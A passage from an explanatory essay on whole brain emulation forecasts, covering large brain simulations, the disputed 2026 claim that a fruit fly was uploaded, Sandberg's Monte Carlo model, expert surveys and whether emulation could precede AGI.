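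### Simulations at human scale

Schons wrote in 2026 that a model published in 2024 by researchers at Fudan University in China was the closest so far to a "true human brain model". They simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired, so the five minutes of activity they simulated would take up to ten hours. Schons blamed the slowness mainly on communication between the GPUs.

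The model used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with four types of receptor. Their wiring came from brain scans made up of 3-millimetre cubes, each of which would contain about two million neurons on average. Such scans can suggest how strongly two regions connect but not which cells connect, so the team had to fill in the individual connections statistically. On average, each neuron had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as it should have. After tuning, activity across the model's cortex correlated at 0.75 with functional MRI recordings. Each fMRI measurement averages over a huge number of cells, so the match is almost no evidence that any particular neuron behaves correctly.

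Neuron counts are a poor guide to progress. In 2005, eight years before the forecast, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. To save memory, the program regenerated its connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. An emulation can't do this, because its connections have to match those of a particular brain.

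### Simulated bodies

A brain model needs inputs, and without a body it has no behaviour to test. It is less clear how closely the body must match the original. People's motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of their own limbs, and hormones from the rest of the body affect mood and motivation. But people who lose a limb or receive a cochlear implant remain themselves, so an approximate body may be enough if the emulation can adapt to it. This is another reason to include learning, which most current models leave out.

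Supercomputers are already fast enough to simulate a convincing environment for all the senses. The roadmap estimated that this would take several hundred trillion FLOPS, less than a thousandth of El Capitan's speed. Researchers have also built detailed simulated bodies for small animals. BAAIWorm's body has 96 muscles and moves through simplified water. The simulated zebrafish simZFish has seven body segments and two cameras for eyes, and its makers also built a robot version that uses sight to hold its position in a current.

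Fruit flies have the most elaborate virtual bodies. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. That network isn't based on a fly's wiring, so its lifelike movement isn't evidence that it models the brain faithfully. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes NeuroMechFly v2, which has virtual eyes and antennae. In 2026 a company connected NeuroMechFly v2 to Shiu's brain model.

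### The claim that a fly had been uploaded

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced a "real uploaded animal". A video that had already spread widely online showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy".

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly worked. Virtual tastes and dust activate the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and uses their activity to set the fly's direction and speed or to start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The brain and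 body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

The brain model therefore influences what the fly does but not how it moves its legs. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) calls this a "puppet effect" and argues that even random signals could produce convincing behaviour through such a body. The foundation, which Koene co-founded, adds that the setting may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. One could test this by scrambling the connectome and seeing whether the fly still finds its food, but Eon's account reports no such test.

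The video also gave a misleading picture of the brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes a cloud of dots shaped like a fly's brain, captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". According to Carboncopies Foundation, the glowing activity came from Lappalainen's vision model, which is separate from the model that controlled the body. Eon Systems acknowledges that its visual signals were "somewhat 'decorative'" and had little effect on behaviour.

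The 91% figure appears to come from Shiu's earlier study, where it was the share of correct predictions about feeding and grooming circuits in a model with no body. It does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Andregg acknowledged that the fly can't form long-term memories and that the team could not trace its motor neurons. Eon Systems went further and warned against taking the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

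Eon showed that a model built from a connectome can choose among a few behaviours in a simulated world. But nobody tested whether the model kept anything the original fly had learned, so by the roadmap's standard it was not an upload. The male fly map published in September 2026 includes the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs, so researchers could now try to replace some of the borrowed controllers with wiring mapped from a fly.

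### Whether data is the main barrier

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. (Shiu, one of its authors, owns shares in Eon.) Work on the worm supports this view. Schons estimates that a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, and the worm has about 300. Researchers have had enough computing power and a wiring diagram for decades without producing a faithful emulation. They lack measurements of how each cell responds to its inputs.

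Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict roughly the next 20 steps of activity, at about 0.7 seconds each. The researchers estimated that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from around 8,400 worms. More recordings of the same kind might still leave a model's inner workings uncertain, so Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to activate the worm's neurons systematically and work out how each one turns inputs into outputs. If a model built from those measurements still failed, the theory would be at fault rather than the quantity of data.

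For human brains, data and algorithms are harder to separate, because software will have to infer from preserved tissue what researchers can't record.

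## The fifty-year date and the social scenarios

A faster computer can't make up for a missing model of how synapses change. WBE has to wait for the slowest of its requirements. If T is the year in which each one is ready, then

T(emulation) = max(T(scan), T(interpretation), T(computer), T(body)).

The latest of several uncertain dates tends to fall later than a forecaster would guess from looking at each one alone. If each of the four had an even chance of being ready by 2050, independently of the others, the chance of having all four by then would be 1 in 16. In the earlier example, an 80% chance for each by 2063 gave a joint chance of about 41%. For even odds of having all four by 2063, each would need a chance of about 84%.

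### Linked requirements and missing ones

The 41% changes if the requirements tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments fund brain research generously, in which case each technology has a 95% chance of being ready by 2063. If they don't, each has a 65% chance. Each technology still has an 80% chance overall, but the joint chance is now

(0.95⁴ + 0.65⁴) / 2 ≈ 50%.

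If the four always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all four succeeding would be 80%. If they competed for the same money, so that progress on one held back the others, it could fall as low as 20%.

A forecast that leaves out a requirement gives too high a probability, which is Alstott's objection to most forecasts of WBE. The 2013 paper's four headings, for example, omit preservation. Destructive scanning needs a brain in which the connections can still be traced. Researchers have preserved animal brains this well, using chemical fixatives followed by cooling. As of 2025 nobody had shown the same across a whole human brain, according to McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. (Biostasis is the preservation of people in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Adding preservation as a fifth independent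 requirement, with an 80% chance of being met, would cut the joint probability from 41% to 33%, unless the forecaster had already allowed for it under scanning.

Preservation probably isn't the slowest requirement, since all the practitioners who answered McKenzie and colleagues' question about it expected at least even odds of success by 2040. But a forecaster can only check this after adding preservation to the list of requirements. Alstott argues that even noisy forecasts can reveal a bottleneck, so researchers who map the required technologies in detail could focus on work that would bring the date forward. This is plausible, since identifying the slowest technology takes less precision than predicting when it will arrive.

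### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, quantified the same reasoning. The model has separate arrival times for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and WBE arrives at the latest of the three. It has no separate date for a simulated body.

Each run starts by drawing a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology with a spread of about one level on the roadmap's scale. That level determines how much computing power the emulation needs. The run then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion and a curve for the future price of computing. Sandberg fitted these curves to past data and made them level off eventually, because physical limits should slow progress. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough computing power to run one emulation in real time.

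Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning and interpretation would begin sometime in the 30 years after 2014. He regarded scanning as an engineering problem and estimated that it would take about ten years from that start, with a standard deviation of ten, based on a comparison with the effort to sequence the human genome. He used a standard deviation of 30 years for turning scans into working models, because nobody can know what kind of problem that is until much of the work is done. The completion dates for the two tasks are partly dependent because both tasks start at the same time.

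Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times, using computing data from Koh and Magee. An earlier version used older data from the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which WBE never arrives | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of dates, if it arrives | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
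| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

The simulation's median of 2064 is one year after the 2013 paper's date of 2063, but the closeness is a coincidence. Eth and colleagues chose a fifty-year window and asked what was likely within it.

The median of 2064 covers only the 80% of runs in which WBE arrives, so the model's overall chance of WBE by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%. The older data make the long-run outlook for computing worse, yet the median moves five years earlier, to 2059, presumably because many of the slowest runs now never finish and so drop out of the calculation. With those data, the overall chance of WBE by 2059 is only about 25%.

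A third version assumes that computing power grows exponentially without ever levelling off. Its median moves to 2115 because the fitted curve follows the slower long-term trend instead of the faster growth after 2000. The choice of curve therefore affects the result more than anything else in the model. Sandberg warned that the results are in many ways a combination of "the author's own guesses". All three versions also assume that the problem of interpreting scans can be solved, and the chances of emulation are lower if it might not be.

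Sandberg's model is stricter than the 2013 forecast in one respect: it requires an emulation to run in real time, while the 2013 abstract sets no minimum speed. A project that ran its emulation 1,000 times slower would need a thousandth of the computing power, so it could succeed earlier in the model runs where hardware is the last requirement met. Such runs may be less common than Sandberg estimated, since on recent trends the fastest supercomputers would reach the roadmap's level 5 around 2040.

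Scanning comes last in only 8% of runs of Sandberg's model, whereas the 2013 paper emphasized probes. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how the two forecasts divide up the work. Eth wanted probes mainly to find out how living synapses and cells process information, which Sandberg's model counts as neuroscience. Scanning or neuroscience comes last in 43% of runs, or 68% with the older data. The low figure for scanning also follows directly from the assumption that it would take about a decade, so it isn't independent evidence that scanning is easy.

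### What experts have said since

The most direct survey is *What are memories made of?* (2025). It drew 312 responses, 33 from researchers who study how the brain stores memories and 279 from people linked to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About three-quarters finished the questionnaire. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each of three species. To count, an emulation had to copy the brain's internal causal structure so closely that its behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's.

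| Median answer | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Based on these answers, the chance of a human emulation by 2063 is below 10%. The typical respondent expected the first mouse emulation around that year. The dates are approximate because respondents chose from a fixed list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory researchers replied, but the invitation described the subject only as the neuroscience of memory, so people are unlikely to have chosen whether to take part based on strong opinions about emulation.

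The survey also bears on the argument for probes. Respondents estimated the chance that an emulation based on a detailed structural map of a preserved animal brain could in theory reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median was 40% if researchers had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from that same animal's brain cells. Many neuroscientists evidently share Eth's doubt that structure is enough, although the question did not specify what kind of instrument would make the recordings.

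Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, collected much earlier dates for a different event, the first computer system to have subjective experience. They surveyed 67 experts, mostly in AI, philosophy and the study of digital minds, whose median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, at 88%, but gave them only a 15% chance of being the first to have it, compared with 50% for machine learning. Several expected WBE in the distant future or after AGI. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

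The 22 biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues were more hopeful about emulation. On average they gave a 62% chance that it would ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025, and 14 of them expected it to be available before any other method of revival. Neither question required a date, so the 62% is compatible with the neuroscientists' median of 2125. Several of the people who ran the survey work for preservation organisations, and they acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be optimists.

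### Cooperation and competition

Whether WBE leads to cooperation or competition may depend partly on how many emulations people can afford when it arrives. Sandberg calls this overshoot and measures it as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run. At an overshoot of around one, an emulation starts to compete with a human worker. If hardware arrives last, overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, so the first emulation could need a billion-dollar computer. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, cheap computers are already available. The most typical half of these runs have an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion or more, and the top tenth at least 10¹⁶. Sandberg was unsure how plausible the most extreme cases are.

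This adds to the roadmap's warning that a late breakthrough would leave society little time to prepare, because thousands of cheap emulations could appear at once. If scanning is the bottleneck, they might all be copies of a few people.

Eth argued in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that people should want emulation to come before other forms of AGI. Developers of an AGI built from the ground up would have to specify human values such as fairness in terms it could use, and might fail. An emulation would start with the values of the person it copied. Brains tolerate small errors, and psychologists already know something about spotting antisocial people. The brain's messy structure would also make it harder for an emulation to improve itself quickly, giving people longer to stop one that turned dangerous.

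The philosopher Nick Bostrom had objected to developing emulation before AGI. He argued that AGI built from the ground up will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, so society must face the transition to AGI anyway, and starting with emulation adds another dangerous transition before it. Eth accepted that the later transition would be more dangerous, but thought emulations would make it safer. Society could emulate unusually able and ethical people, whose emulations would think faster than biological humans and could work on the problem. The emulations could also give an AI far more examples of human judgement to learn from.

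This argument is persuasive only if whoever chooses the people to be copied considers safety. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world where the market chooses them. In Eth's summary, hiring an emulation becomes cheaper than hiring a person, and emulations multiply rapidly and take over almost all work. Employers copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson expects typical emulations to be smarter, more patient and less error-prone than most people today, and finds weaker evidence that they would be more law-abiding and better at coordinating. But their economy would be far more competitive than ours, and Eth conceded that companies racing to build AGI in it might treat safeguards as optional.

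Hanson's world doesn't fit neatly on the 2013 paper's scale from cooperative to competitive, because its inhabitants might cooperate well as individuals while their employers compete fiercely. For that world to come about, emulation has to arrive, become cheaper than human labour and reshape the economy before anyone builds another kind of AGI.

### If AGI comes first

That order now looks unlikely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. By contrast, only 2.4% of the emulation arrivals in Sandberg's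 main model come before 2040.

Shorter AGI forecasts at first made some people keener on emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to consider whether a concerted effort could produce emulations in time to reduce the risks from AGI. Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome suggested uploading a person might be possible within five years, and that scanning every synapse would cost less than $100 million. More recent estimates of the cost of a first human connectome are about a thousand times higher.

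*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) concludes that emulation will probably come too late. Even if AGI did all the intellectual work, technicians would still have to prepare tissue, grow neurons for experiments and test the method on a mouse. The essay estimates that this would take six months if everything goes right, and more likely over a year. Running one of the first emulations at one to five times human speed might then take 20,000 of today's AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. A person or an AI could do the same work for a small fraction of that cost. Emulations could still help if governments halted AI development long enough to build them, but the essay considers such a halt unlikely.

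Some opponents of emulation research think it could do harm well before it succeeds, because researchers will understand parts of the brain long before they can copy a whole one. AI developers could use that knowledge to build systems with human abilities but without human values. Eth worried similarly in 2017 that most technologies leading to WBE also lead to AGI loosely based on the brain, which Bostrom and Eth both considered the most dangerous kind. Eth favoured nanoscale probes partly because a faithful copy needs them more than a loose imitation does.

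How much this matters depends on what AI developers still have to learn from brains. They built current systems by training large networks, with little help from detailed brain maps, and the 2026 essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. If progress from training large networks stalls, brain research becomes more valuable to AI developers and, in the opponents' view, more dangerous. Carboncopies, which promotes emulation, argues for funding it now because progress towards AGI might in that case depend on insights from the human brain.

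The early arrival of advanced AI would mostly make the 2063 date easier to meet. Software already does much of the proofreading that once made large connectomes unaffordable. In the survey for The Transmitter's *Special Report 2025* (2025), neuroscientists often named AI and deep learning among the most transformative tools of the previous five years. Sandberg's model leaves out this acceleration. If AGI arrived in the 2040s and could produce an emulation within ten years, the forecast would come true on time, though emulation would come after AGI.

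Somebody would still have to pay for emulation. AI that can do the work removes the commercial reason for emulating workers, and AGI already in use removes Eth's reason for developing emulation first. The wish to survive death would remain as a reason. Of McKenzie and colleagues' 22 practitioners, 16 at least leaned towards the view that emulating them would genuinely revive them. If such people became the main customers, the competition for jobs that Hanson describes would matter less than who controlled the computers their emulations ran on.
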